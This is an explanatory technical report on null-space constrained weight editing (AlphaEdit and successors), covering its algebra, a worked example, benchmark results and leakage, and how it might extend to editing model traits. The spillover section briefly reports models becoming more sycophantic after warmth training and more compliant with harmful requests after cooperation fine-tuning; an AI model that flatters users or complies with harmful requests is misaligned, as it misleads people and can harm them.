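# Null-space constrained weight updates for editing traits and values in language models

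## Facts, dispositions and the side effects of editing them

Model editing changes a trained language model's behavior by altering a small part of its weights instead of training it again. Researchers developed it to edit facts. For example, if a model names a head of state who has since left office, an editor can rewrite the few weights behind that answer. Those weights also contribute to many other answers, and much of the field's work has gone into keeping the others unchanged. One remedy is the null-space constraint, which *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied to fact editing. It permits only weight changes that preserve a chosen body of knowledge.

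Language models also have dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how they respond, such as a personality trait, a moral leaning, honesty or readiness to refuse. Developers may want to edit these too, and in principle the constraint is easy to apply because the weights and the algebra are the same. But it is hard to specify what the edit should preserve, for reasons that have to do with what editors think they are doing when they change a fact.

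### A weight matrix as a memory

Most current language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two blocks in every layer in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to find and alter the parts of a model behind a given behaviour. The attention block moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward network", works on each token separately.

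An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first stretches the token's vector into a wider one, typically four times as wide, and a non-linear function then damps some of its entries and lets others through. The second matrix maps the result back to the original width, and the layer adds that to the token's running vector. Editors mostly work on the second matrix, usually written W. The activation that enters W, for a given token in a given context, is the key vector. What W returns is the output vector:

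output = W × key

(Editing papers call the output a "value", which has nothing to do with moral values.)

The idea that this amounts to a memory comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). That paper conjectured that each unit in the wide middle of the block responds to some pattern in the text, and that the part of the second matrix attached to that unit favours the tokens that tend to follow the pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this picture. Fact editors use a variant in which the entire activation entering W is one key and the entire result is one output. They regard W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. A single matrix can store many pairs if multiplying it by each key gives something close to the output paired with that key. For example, when the key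 stands for "Space Needle", the output includes the information "in Seattle", among other things.

A memory of this kind spreads every pair across the whole matrix, so the Space Needle has no separate slot and its pair shares its numbers with every other pair. This sharing causes all the side effects of editing W. If an editor changes W to give a new output for one key, the outputs for other keys also change, by an amount that depends on how much those keys overlap with the direction of the change.

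### Locate, then edit

This picture led to an approach called locate-then-edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced its founding method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Few people would now choose ROME for practical work, but most later editing methods still use parts of it.

The locating step, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenters record every internal activation. In the second, they add noise to the tokens of the subject's name, and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded activation and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of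 the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of that effect came through the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

The edit itself then takes three steps. Suppose the new "fact" is that Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

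1. Find the key. The editor runs the name "Pierre Curie" through the model after a number of short random texts and averages the activation that enters W at the last token of the name.
2. Find the output. By gradient descent, the editor searches for a vector that, in place of W's usual output at that token, makes the model say "medicine". A second term in the search holds the model's general description of Pierre Curie close to what it was.
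3. Change W so that the key gives the new output, while disturbing as little as possible the outputs for keys sampled from Wikipedia text.

Such an edit can be checked almost mechanically, by testing whether the model gives the new answer when the question is reworded and still gives the old answers about other people. After the Curie edit, two rival methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while ROME left his field unchanged. To test this at scale, the same researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, generally with two paraphrases and ten questions about neighbouring subjects for each. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the model prefer the new answer on 96.4% of paraphrases, and the model kept the old answer on 75.4% of the neighbouring questions, against 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on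 the same two measures.

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which solves for thousands of key-output pairs together and spreads the change over several consecutive MLP layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. In the same paper, 10,000 consecutive ROME edits reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%.

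Later work cast doubt on both steps of the approach, locating a fact and editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where tracing places a fact can differ from the layers where an edit succeeds. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits one by one, rather than in a batch, and found that scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily. The null-space constraint addresses this decline.

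### What is different about a trait

An edit such as "the capital of X is Y" has a subject, and the last token of the subject's name supplies the key. The right answer is a word or two long. The question can be phrased in a few ways, and a short list of neighbouring facts (the capitals of other countries, other facts about X) should not change.

An edit such as "be less agreeable" has no subject whose name could supply a key, and no target word. The outward difference can also be slight, as an example from Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* shows. They steered a model, adding a vector to its activations while it ran and leaving the weights alone, and asked it what to do about Taden, who was not doing his share of a group project. Steered towards high agreeableness, the model advised a respectful approach, perhaps in a group discussion, to get everyone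 working together. Steered towards low agreeableness, it advised a direct private talk that set clear expectations. With no steering, it also advised a direct private talk. All three replies are sensible, and they differ in emphasis rather than in any single word. The trait could show again in the next reply, on a different subject.

Measuring a trait takes more work than measuring a fact. CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 traits and uses at least 100 test questions for each, with a second language model as judge. The judge discarded replies that offered no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100.

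One way around the difficulty is to tie the trait to a subject. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, edited the personality that a model shows in its opinion of a named topic, such as the band Coldplay. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and other fact editors to moral judgements about particular actions. Both make the task resemble fact editing, but they change a specific opinion when the aim was to change a general tendency.

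Some dispositions cause more of this trouble than others. Conditional dispositions appear only on a recognisable class of inputs. The standard example is refusal of harmful requests. An editor can collect plenty of harmful requests, such as asking for help to sabotage a colleague, and plenty of harmless ones, such as asking for a soup recipe. The border is not perfectly clean, since models sometimes refuse harmless questions such as how to kill a Windows process, but most inputs fall clearly on one side of it. Other dispositions, such as agreeableness, are pervasive. Agreeableness can affect advice about Taden, comments on an essay, or the way a model tells someone that their arithmetic is wrong, so an editor cannot set aside any class of ordinary conversation as free of it.

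### Spillover

Spillover is a change in traits, values or abilities that the editor did not intend. The Millikan error is a small example, in which an edit to one fact affected another. Edits to traits spill over to things less closely related to the target.

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100,000 short dialogues written to express high or low levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then tested the models on mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Models trained to be highly agreeable generally did better on the reasoning tests than those trained to be disagreeable, although the tests have nothing to do with being pleasant. A developer who picks the less agreeable model therefore generally gets lower reasoning accuracy too. Because the comparison is between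 trained models, it does not show whether the disagreeable models fell below their starting point or the agreeable ones rose above it.

There is also evidence that niceness and competence do not always go together in these systems. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, that is, readier to tell users what they want to hear. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play a range of characters, and in nine of the models the more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic. However, most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none. Lowering agreeableness might therefore reduce accuracy and increase honesty to some extent, or do something else, depending on how one defines and changes the trait.

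Spillover is also not always easy to define. Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguish side effects that mirror human patterns from those with no clear parallel in human personality. They found that steering a model towards agreeableness made it agree more with stereotypes. This could be an accident, or it could be part of what agreeableness means when the user's opinion is a bad one. The model's weights don't determine which it is, so the editor has to decide before choosing what to preserve.

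The best measurements of the size of spillover come from Hunter and colleagues. They pushed each of 24 traits in turn, using instructions, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and scored all the others. In 237 successful runs, the average shift in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the shift in the target, and stronger pushes brought larger side effects. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a similar ratio for the Big Five alone, measuring how far the other traits move per unit of movement in the target. Some of the shifts Hunter and colleagues found are the opposite of what one would expect. Fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness by about half a standard deviation, on the study's log-odds scale, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. These individual figures deserve less weight than the overall ratio because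 the study ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

Not all of these side effects come from the target trait. Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach nothing in particular also changed the traits, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards its base version, the model before it was trained to be an assistant. A more careful way of changing the weights might avoid those side effects. The rest are hard to predict. The best predictions of how fine-tuning would change one model came from the results of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual changes. Claude Opus 5.5, given the trait definitions and the test questions, reached only about 0.35.

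Trait edits are difficult for any method that works by protecting things named in advance. For a fact edit, the editor can draw up a workable list of what should stay the same, because the list consists of other facts, and a large sample from Wikipedia will do. An edit to agreeableness should preserve the model's arithmetic, its honesty, its refusals and the rest of its character. Nobody has a list of those, and many of them also shape the replies that the edit is supposed to change, so it is unclear what the constraint should protect.

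## How the null-space constraint protects facts

MEMIT is designed to edit facts while disturbing a large sample of other facts as little as possible. AlphaEdit uses the same kind of sample, but it rules out every weight change that would disturb the sample, then searches for the best edit among the changes that remain. Attempts to edit dispositions reuse each step of the algebra, which needs little more than matrix multiplication.

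### Two errors in one sum

AlphaEdit is a modification of MEMIT, so the derivation starts there. Suppose an editor wants to change 100 facts at once. Each fact has a key vector and a new output vector that W should return for it. Placed side by side as columns, the keys form a matrix K1, the edit set, and the new outputs form a matrix V1. The facts to keep supply two more matrices: K0, the preserved set, and V0, the outputs that W already returns for those keys. The editor needs an update Δ such that W + Δ returns V1 for K1 and still returns V0 for K0. MEMIT puts both aims into one sum and minimises it:

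‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖²

The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The left half is the editing error, the distance between the new outputs and their targets. The right half is the preservation error. Since W already maps K0 to V0, this error is ‖ΔK0‖², which measures how much the update changes the preserved outputs.

A sum of squares like this has an exact solution. Write R for V1 − WK1, the gap between the outputs the editor wants and the outputs W gives now. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

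Δ = RK1ᵀ(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁻¹ denotes the inverse.

Nobody can list the keys that a model stored during training, so K0 is unknown, but the formula requires only the product K0K0ᵀ. To estimate it, Meng and colleagues assumed in the MEMIT paper that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the inputs W receives. They averaged kkᵀ over such a sample and multiplied the average by a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones.

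The objective adds the editing error to the preservation error, which is weighted by λ, so the solution can reduce the first by increasing the second. Fang and colleagues argued that earlier methods gave too much weight to the edit and controlled preservation too little. The damage accumulates over successive batches of edits until the model stops writing coherent sentences. A larger λ would slow this, but the edits would fall short of their targets.

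### Removing the trade-off

AlphaEdit takes the preservation error out of the sum and forces it to be zero. The condition is ΔK0 = 0, and its effect takes one line to check:

(W + Δ)K0 = WK0 + ΔK0 = WK0 = V0

ΔK0 = 0 means every row of Δ is perpendicular to every preserved key. The directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys make up the null space (strictly, the left null space of K0). A weight change along those directions can be any size, because multiplying it by a preserved key always gives zero.

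AlphaEdit imposes the condition with a projector, a square matrix P that removes the part of an update outside the null space and leaves the rest unchanged. The method then searches for an update of the form ΔP instead of Δ, so ΔPK0 = 0 for any Δ.

The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adam-NSCL, an algorithm that projects each training step into the null space of each layer's inputs from earlier tasks.

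### Building the projector

In practice, K0 encodes 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, each a triplet of subject, relation and object. A matrix with 100,000 columns is awkward to work with, so AlphaEdit can instead use the product K0K0ᵀ, which has the same null space. The product is far smaller, a square matrix whose width is the length of a single key, however many keys K0 contains.

A direction x is in the null space of K0K0ᵀ exactly when it is perpendicular to every preserved key. If x is perpendicular to every preserved key, then xᵀK0 = 0, so xᵀK0K0ᵀ = 0 and x is in the null space. Conversely, if xᵀK0K0ᵀ = 0, then multiplying on the right by x gives xᵀK0K0ᵀx = 0. The left side is the sum of the squared dot products of x with each preserved key. A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, so x must be perpendicular to every preserved key.

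An eigenvector of K0K0ᵀ is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of its squared dot products with the preserved keys. The eigenvalue is therefore large when the keys together overlap strongly with that direction, and zero when none of them has any component along it.

Building P for one layer takes four steps:

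1. Run the preserved facts through the model, record the key vectors that enter W at that layer, and compute K0K0ᵀ.
2. Split K0K0ᵀ into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. (The code uses singular value decomposition, which amounts to the same thing for a matrix of this kind.)
3. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 10⁻².
4. Put the remaining eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Û, and set P = ÛÛᵀ.

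In theory, the third step should keep only eigenvalues of exactly zero. These rarely occur in real data, because there are many more preserved keys than dimensions in a key, and together the keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction. Wang and colleagues had already called it unrealistic to count on exact zeros, so they kept the directions whose singular values fell within a chosen multiple of the smallest one. They checked this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a multiple of 50, and the directions they treated as unused accounted for less than 5% of the total at every layer. Fang and colleagues instead used a fixed eigenvalue threshold of 10⁻². Both methods give only an approximate null space, so the preserved outputs can still change slightly, an effect this report calls leakage.

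P depends only on the preserved set, not on the facts the editor wants to change, so the editor can compute it once for each layer and reuse it for any later edit.

### Solving for the update

With preservation left to P, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖²

The first term is the editing error, as before. The second, ‖ΔP‖², is a ridge term that penalises the size of the update and keeps the solution stable. The final term protects earlier edits by penalising any change in the outputs for Kp, the keys of facts edited in previous batches. It is needed because the preserved set represents only what the model knew before any editing, so it doesn't include those facts.

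To solve this, set the derivative to zero again and use two properties of a projector: it is symmetric, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The result is

ΔP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I) = RK1ᵀP

and therefore

ΔP = RK1ᵀP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which comes from the ridge term. Adding it guarantees that the inverse exists. The rest of the bracket has no negative eigenvalues, and adding I raises each eigenvalue by 1, so none can be zero.

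For a model that has already had some edits, the MEMIT solution is

Δ = RK1ᵀ(KpKpᵀ + K1K1ᵀ + K0K0ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit inserts P into MEMIT's formula and replaces K0K0ᵀ with I. Fang and colleagues describe the change as a single line of code, but it alters how updates are penalized. MEMIT penalizes weight changes along a direction in proportion to that direction's eigenvalue, so it discourages changes along heavily used directions but still allows them. AlphaEdit blocks changes along any direction whose eigenvalue is above the threshold and applies the same penalty to all directions below it.

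Earlier edits get weaker protection than the original knowledge. They are only a term in the sum being minimized, so the solution can trade accuracy on them for accuracy on the new edit, as MEMIT does with old knowledge. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *EvoEdit* that the projector P stays fixed while the term for earlier edits keeps growing, so each new batch has less freedom than the one before. Their method updates P after every batch.

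Lyu and colleagues also rearranged the solution into a form that is easier to use by hand. With no earlier edits to consider, it reads

ΔP = R(K1ᵀPK1 + I)⁻¹K1ᵀP

The matrix to invert now has one row per fact in the batch instead of one per entry of a key. The P at the far right also shows that the whole update lies in the null space.

### A worked example

Suppose keys have three entries and W has a single row, (2, 1, 0), so each output is one number. The preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their outputs are 2 and 1. The new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its current output is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the target is 3, so the gap R is 1.8.

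Without the preservation constraint, the smallest update that closes the gap points along the new key and equals 1.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.08, 0, 1.44). It makes the new key's output exactly 3. But the new key and the first preserved key both have a nonzero first entry, so the update also raises the preserved key's output by 1.08, from 2 to 3.08, which is the same kind of error as the Millikan error.

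With the constraint, P keeps the third entry of an update and sets the others to zero, because the preserved keys use only the first two directions. Only the new key's third entry, 0.8, can then contribute to the change in its output. Closing the gap of 1.8 therefore requires raising the third weight by 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25, so the update is (0, 0, 2.25). The new output reaches 3, and both preserved outputs do not change.

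| Update to W | Size of update | First preserved output | Second preserved output | New output (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| (1.08, 0, 1.44), no projection | 1.8 | 3.08 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 2.25), projected | 2.25 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0.88), projected, with ridge term | 0.88 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

The projected update is larger, 2.25 against 1.8, because it must produce the same change in output using only part of the key. Simply deleting the forbidden entries from the unprojected update would leave (0, 0, 1.44) and give a new output of about 2.35, well short of the target. AlphaEdit therefore puts P inside the sum and solves for the best update within the null space. If the new key had lain entirely in the first two directions, no permitted update could have changed its output.

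The last row of the table adds the ridge term at its printed weight of 1. In the form that Lyu and colleagues gave, K1ᵀPK1 is the squared length of the free part of the key, 0.8² = 0.64. The third weight rises by 1.8 × 0.8 / (0.64 + 1), or about 0.88, and the output reaches only 1.9, so the edit covers 0.64 / 1.64 = 39% of the gap. The ridge term weakens the edit much less when the free part of the key is longer. If its squared length were 10, the edit would cover 91% of the gap.

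Minimizing MEMIT's sum in this example gives (0, 0, 2.25), the same solution as the projected update without the ridge term. Because one direction is completely free, both errors in the sum can reach zero together. Real keys make at least slight use of nearly every direction, so the two methods give different updates. MEMIT's update then leaves some of each error, while AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as if they were free and allows no change in the rest.

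### Where the target outputs come from

The example gave the target as 3. For a real fact, AlphaEdit finds the target by gradient descent, as ROME does. Like MEMIT, it searches for a change to the running vector of the subject's last token at the last layer to be edited, whereas ROME searches for a new output for a single W. On LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, Fang and colleagues ran 25 steps of this search for each fact.

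The search yields one desired change at one layer, but the edit covers several. For LLaMA3-8B, the editor updates layers 4 to 8 in order. At layer 4, it sets the gap R to a fifth of the desired change. After updating that layer, it runs the model again to measure how much of the change is still missing, and sets R at layer 5 to a quarter of the remainder. The fraction keeps growing until layer 8, where R is the whole remainder. Any shortfall at one layer, such as the one the ridge term causes, is therefore included in the remainder for the next.

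### Why preservation carries forward

When several layers are edited, each layer's projector comes from keys recorded in the original model. If preservation is exact, the keys for the preserved facts stay the same after each edit, so the projectors remain valid. The keys for the facts being edited do change, because a change to layer 4, for example, alters what layer 5 receives. The editor therefore runs the model again after each layer to update them.

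When the edited model processes a preserved text, the keys that enter W at layer 4 match the ones the editor recorded for the preserved set, because nothing below layer 4 has changed. The update adds zero to their outputs and the rest of layer 4 is untouched, so layer 5 receives exactly what it received before the edit. The keys that enter W there also match the recorded ones, and the same argument applies at every layer up to the final prediction. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues prove the result this way for a general network, first layer by layer and then over successive training steps. The second part matters for long series of edits because it shows that the preserved keys never change, so the original projector remains correct after any number of batches.

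The argument holds for a whole text only if the preserved set covers the key of every token in it. Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so if the update changes the output at one uncovered token, the outputs at all later tokens may change too. The argument also requires the change at each layer to be exactly zero, which the threshold of 10⁻² does not ensure.

### Results on 2,000 facts

The main experiment made 2,000 edits to each of three models, in 20 consecutive batches of 100. The edits came from two collections: CounterFact, the set of false facts introduced with ROME, and ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer pairs. On CounterFact, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and specificity is the share of questions about neighbouring subjects on which it still prefers the correct answer. In percentages, Fang and colleagues reported:

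| Model | Efficacy before editing | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Specificity before editing | Specificity, MEMIT | Specificity, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.9 | 65.7 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 16.2 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

People usually quote the LLaMA3-8B result, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained almost the same figures. Efficacy and specificity each compare just two answers, so a model damaged enough to choose at random would score about 50% on both. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, LLaMA3-8B was close to that on specificity and not far above it on efficacy. AlphaEdit's 33-point lead in efficacy on this model is therefore due in large part to the damage MEMIT did. On GPT-J, where MEMIT works well, the lead is about one point. AlphaEdit's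 gain in specificity is more consistent, between 6 and 16 points on all three models.

Other tests also show that AlphaEdit does less damage to the model's general abilities than rival methods. Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B on six general language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting ungrammatical sentences. After 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, the scores were about the same as before editing. With the rival methods, they were falling towards zero by 2,000 edits. Adding the projection to three existing editors, including MEMIT, improved their editing scores by 28% on average and their general ability by 43%, which suggests that much of AlphaEdit's benefit comes from the projection itself.

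The text samples show the difference more clearly. One of the false facts was that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania. After the MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL answered a prompt about travelling there with a string of fragments about seas and islands. After the AlphaEdit edits, it wrote fluent sentences recommending a stay in "Bari, the capital of Romania", although Bari is in Italy.

### Why specificity still fell

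Specificity on LLaMA3-8B fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though the constraint is meant to leave other facts unchanged. Random choice would score 50%, so the model lost more than half of its margin above chance. Specificity also fell on the other two models.

Leakage may account for some of this fall, but the fall could occur without it. The guarantee covers only the preserved keys and their linear combinations. CounterFact's specificity questions are about subjects close to the edited ones, and a random sample of Wikipedia facts may not cover their keys. In the worked example, the key (0, 0.6, 0.8) is not covered and is in neither the edit set nor the preserved set. The unprojected update (1.08, 0, 1.44) moves its output by 1.15, while the projected update (0, 0, 2.25) moves it by 1.8, as much as it moves the output for the edited fact. The constraint confines the change to directions that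 the preserved set leaves free and also makes the change larger, so an unlisted fact that relies on those directions can be disturbed more than it would be without the constraint.

The ZsRE results fit this explanation. The ZsRE specificity test uses questions unrelated to the edited facts, which a random sample is more likely to cover. LLaMA3-8B's score on it did not fall (31.9% before editing, 32.6% after). The comparison is loose because the score measures how often the model's most probable answer is right, and LLaMA3-8B got most of those questions wrong before editing.

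Fang and colleagues also tested GRACE, which stores edits in a separate lookup table and leaves the weights unchanged, but it did not solve the problem either. On LLaMA3-8B, its specificity was 72.2%, slightly higher than AlphaEdit's, but the new answer carried over to reworded questions only 50.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for AlphaEdit. An edit that reaches every rewording of a question has to act on keys that were not used to make it, and some neighbouring facts have similar keys.

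## Where the protection leaks

Some of AlphaEdit's damage to neighboring facts affects keys that the preserved set does not cover. Leakage also slightly changes the outputs for covered keys at each edit, and over thousands of edits these changes can ruin a model.

### A null space that contains only zero

K0K0ᵀ is a sum with one term, kkᵀ, for each preserved key. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) explains that such a sum becomes invertible once it includes as many independent keys as a key has entries. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent keys are enough, and MEMIT's sample contains 44 million tokens. When K0K0ᵀ is invertible, it has no zero eigenvalues, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to every preserved key. The only update that satisfies ΔK0 = 0 exactly is then Δ = 0.

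AlphaEdit gets round this with its eigenvalue threshold. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured what this costs. They define leakage as

leakage = ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖

This equals ‖ΔK0‖, the square root of MEMIT's preservation error. Splitting it along the eigenvectors u of K0K0ᵀ shows what it depends on:

leakage² = sum over all u of (eigenvalue of u) × ‖Δu‖²

The projector removes every term whose eigenvalue is above the threshold. The remaining eigenvalues are at most 10⁻², so the leakage is at most a tenth of the size of the update, ‖Δ‖. If the editor averages over the preserved keys instead of summing, the same limit applies to the typical leakage per key. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026), which presents a method for merging edits from several institutions, gives a similar bound for a single update. Both bounds grow with the size of the update, which the projector does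 not limit.

Adding a third preserved key, (0, 0, 0.05), to the worked example shows this. K0K0ᵀ then has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0.0025, so it has no true null space. But 0.0025 is below the threshold, so AlphaEdit still treats the third direction as free and makes the same update, (0, 0, 2.25). The output for the added key changes by 0.05 × 2.25 = 0.1125. A second edit that raises the third weight by the same amount doubles the error.

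### Leakage grows with the number of edits

Liu and colleagues tracked leakage on LLaMA3-8B over 2,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit's leakage grew as the edits accumulated and often exceeded MEMIT's, with or without the term that protects earlier edits.

AlphaEdit can cause more disturbance than MEMIT, even though AlphaEdit is meant to forbid disturbance and MEMIT only penalizes it. The likely reason is that AlphaEdit, unlike MEMIT, penalizes change equally along all directions with eigenvalues below the threshold. Change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 gets the same penalty as change along one with an eigenvalue of 0.000001, so the penalty doesn't steer the update away from directions that leak more.

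The term that protects earlier edits also slows the decline in general ability. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller total change in the weights. When the keys of different edits overlap, independent updates add up in the same directions. The extra term pushes each new update away from directions that earlier edits used, which keeps the sum smaller. They prove this reduction for series of edits whose updates do not oppose one another. Doubling MEMIT's preservation weight to 30,000, which shrinks every update, also slowed the growth of the total change but made the edits less effective.

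The benefit also depends on which token the editor targets. The last token of the subject's name differs from one fact to the next. Liu and colleagues instead tried the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with the extra term in place, efficacy on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits was 54.7% at that token, compared with 96.8% at the subject, and it fell to zero by 2,000 edits. A disposition has no subject name to attach an edit to, so a series of disposition edits could easily interfere with one another in the same way.

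### Restoring the penalty

BetaEdit keeps the projector and puts MEMIT's preservation penalty back inside it, so that leakage along the open directions has a cost again. It also adds the keys of all past edits to the protected set, which gives the matrix

C = λK0K0ᵀ + (sum of KᵢKᵢᵀ over past edits)

The update is then

ΔP = RK1ᵀP(K1K1ᵀP + CP + βI)⁻¹

where β is the weight of the ridge term. BetaEdit recomputes P from C every 1,000 edits, because doing so after each edit would be slow.

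Liu and colleagues tested the method with one edit at a time, which is harder than editing in batches of 100. They also scored it more strictly than Fang and colleagues did, counting an edit as a success only if the new answer was the model's most probable output. Efficacy on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, in percentages, was:

| Method | CounterFact, 300 edits | CounterFact, 5,000 | CounterFact, 10,000 | ZsRE, 300 edits | ZsRE, 5,000 | ZsRE, 10,000 |
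|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

All three methods included the term for earlier edits, and on this model MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on both collections. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit still had 82.6% efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits, close to BetaEdit's 86.0% and far above MEMIT's 27.2%.

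After 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct still scored 57.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Liu and colleagues removed either the penalty or the refreshed projector, efficacy was zero by 5,000 edits. Even with both, specificity, which measures whether neighboring facts stay intact, fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits on the same strict scoring.

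The remedy also brings back the trade-off between preserving old knowledge and making edits fully effective, which AlphaEdit was designed to remove. With a penalty weight λ of 0 or 10, leakage ruined the model within 5,000 edits. With a weight of 10,000, the model kept its old knowledge but the edits fell short of their targets, so the editor has to find a value in between.

### How much the projector contributes

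If leakage depends on the size of the update, the ridge term may provide some of the protection usually attributed to the projector. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A key in this model has 14,336 entries, and only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. The projector removed only those directions, so it was almost the identity matrix.

With the ridge term kept the same, AlphaEdit had nearly identical scores for efficacy, paraphrases and specificity with and without the projector across most ridge weights. The ridge weight mattered much more. At 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the scores collapsed. Between 10⁻³ and 1, the average score on this model changed by less than one point, so the ridge term has to be strong enough but does not need fine tuning.

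Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy. The new keys lie partly in the directions used by the preserved facts, so an edit confined to the remaining directions can use only part of each key.

Fang and colleagues improved other editors by adding the projection, which suggests that it helps, but the test by Yang and colleagues is more direct because it changes only the projector. However, that test covers only editing scores, and the few dozen directions that P removes are the most heavily used, so they might matter more for general ability. Still, a good preservation score after using AlphaEdit on a disposition doesn't prove that the null space worked, because a small enough update will also score well.

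### Breakdown after thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the original editing scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000 on four models. At 5,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy and specificity were both within about five points of chance (50%) on every model. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up.

By 10,000 edits, efficacy rose again to 69.4% on LLaMA3-8B and 97.8% on GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. The 5,000-edit figures may be wrong, because it is hard to see how 5,000 more edits could repair a ruined model. Their other tests also fit badly with a collapse at exactly 5,000 edits, when GPT-J scored 0.77 on judging the sentiment of film reviews, slightly better than its 0.75 before editing.

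The result at 10,000 edits is better supported, at least for LLaMA3-8B, because Lyu and colleagues found much the same. They measured 66.8% efficacy and 51.8% specificity for AlphaEdit, compared with 98.3% and 63.9% for their own method, EvoEdit. They also found that after 2,000 edits made one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and 2% with EvoEdit.

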